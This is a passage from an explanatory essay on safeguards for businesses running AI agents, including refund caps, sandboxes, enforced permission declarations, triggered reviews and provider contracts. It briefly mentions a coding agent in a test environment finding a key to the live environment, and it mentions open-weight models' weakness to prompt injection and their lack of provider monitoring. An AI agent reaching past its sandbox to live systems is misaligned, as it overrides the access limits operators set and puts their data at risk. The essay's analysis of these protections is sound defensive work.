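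An insurer could start with a low limit on payouts and require caps as a condition of cover. Over time, the claims it receives might become a useful record of wrong refunds, since a business has to produce its bank statements to be paid. Until then, some small firms would probably find the cover overpriced or unavailable.

### Models that no provider watches

Operators who dislike a provider's checks can move to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An operator that runs the model on its own computers has no outside company reading its traffic or suspending its account, which a clinic may want for its patients' messages. But it also loses the provider's classifiers, misalignment monitoring and spending limits. Operators can instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but the host may not offer the same checks.

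The hire shop would be taking a considerable risk, because open-weight models did much worse than the best closed ones in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests. For an agent that reads email from strangers, that weakness probably matters more than an occasional false alarm.

Some people therefore worry that stricter safeguards could make matters worse by driving customers away. That depends on how many leave. As an invented example, suppose a new check halves accidents among the customers who stay, while those who leave have twice as many accidents as before. If 10% leave, total accidents still fall by 35%. More than a third of customers would have to leave before the total rose. If the check prevented only a tenth of accidents among those who stay, the total would rise once more than about one customer in eleven left.

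The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse, because a banned fraudster has a strong reason to switch to another provider. It is also a good reason not to rely on the model provider for every protection. A payment company's refund limit, a database host's deletion delay and the operator's legal duties all apply whichever model the agent uses.

### Sandboxes, declarations and triggered reviews

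Ready-made sandboxes would make testing easier. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes are places to run code, but the hire shop needs a simulated version of its business, with a mailbox that can't send, a payment account with no money in it and a copy of the bookings. A provider or a payment company could supply most of this as a template. That might cut the job from 90 minutes to 20, and more owners would then do it.

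Sandbox testing reveals only the faults that somebody tests for, and the agent must have no way out of the sandbox. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a key to the live environment.

With permission declarations, operators would state at sign-up the largest refund their agents can issue, the most refunds they can issue in a day, whether they can delete anything, and who receives alerts. Anthropic's terms already require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use its services. Processing the form automatically would avoid bringing back the queue that OpenAI abolished in 2022.

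A form alone would add little, because an owner who doesn't know what the database password allows will fill it in wrongly. It would be more useful if the provider enforced the answers. If the shop had declared a limit of ten refunds a day, the API could refuse to return an eleventh refund call, even when each refund belonged to a separate email. The provider would need to keep a count for each account, but not the emails.

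Under a triggered review, an operator could connect an ordinary lookup tool immediately but would have to answer further questions before using one that moves money or deletes data. The operator could do the review itself, providing evidence of a cap and a restored backup. Only agents that could seriously harm other people would need an outside reviewer. The trigger is the weak point because a tool's description may not show what the tool can do.

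| Accident | Ready-made sandbox | Enforced declaration | Triggered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank booking number deletes every booking | Helps if somebody tests a blank | Helps only if the API can tell that a blank breaks the declared limit | Should at least ensure a backup, if the tool triggers it |
| Sixty refunds of £80 instead of £10 | Probably misses a one-off instruction | Stops after ten; £700 overpaid instead of £4,200 | Helps if it leads to a cap |
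| PocketOS agent finds a live key | No help while the key is within reach | Little help, since a coding agent needs broad permissions | Helps if the reviewer looks for stray keys |

Sandboxes seem the easiest of these safeguards to introduce, since they restrict nobody and require no new data from customers. Enforced declarations would do more to control refunds, but providers may hesitate to collect them, because a provider that knows an agent has no refund limit and lets it run anyway might find it harder to deny responsibility.

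Contracts could give both providers and operators a reason to take part. OpenAI already makes its intellectual property indemnity depend partly on customers using its safety features. A provider could similarly cover the first £5,000 of mistaken refunds for operators who declare their limits and leave the enforcement on. The provider would then have a financial interest in checking that those limits work.
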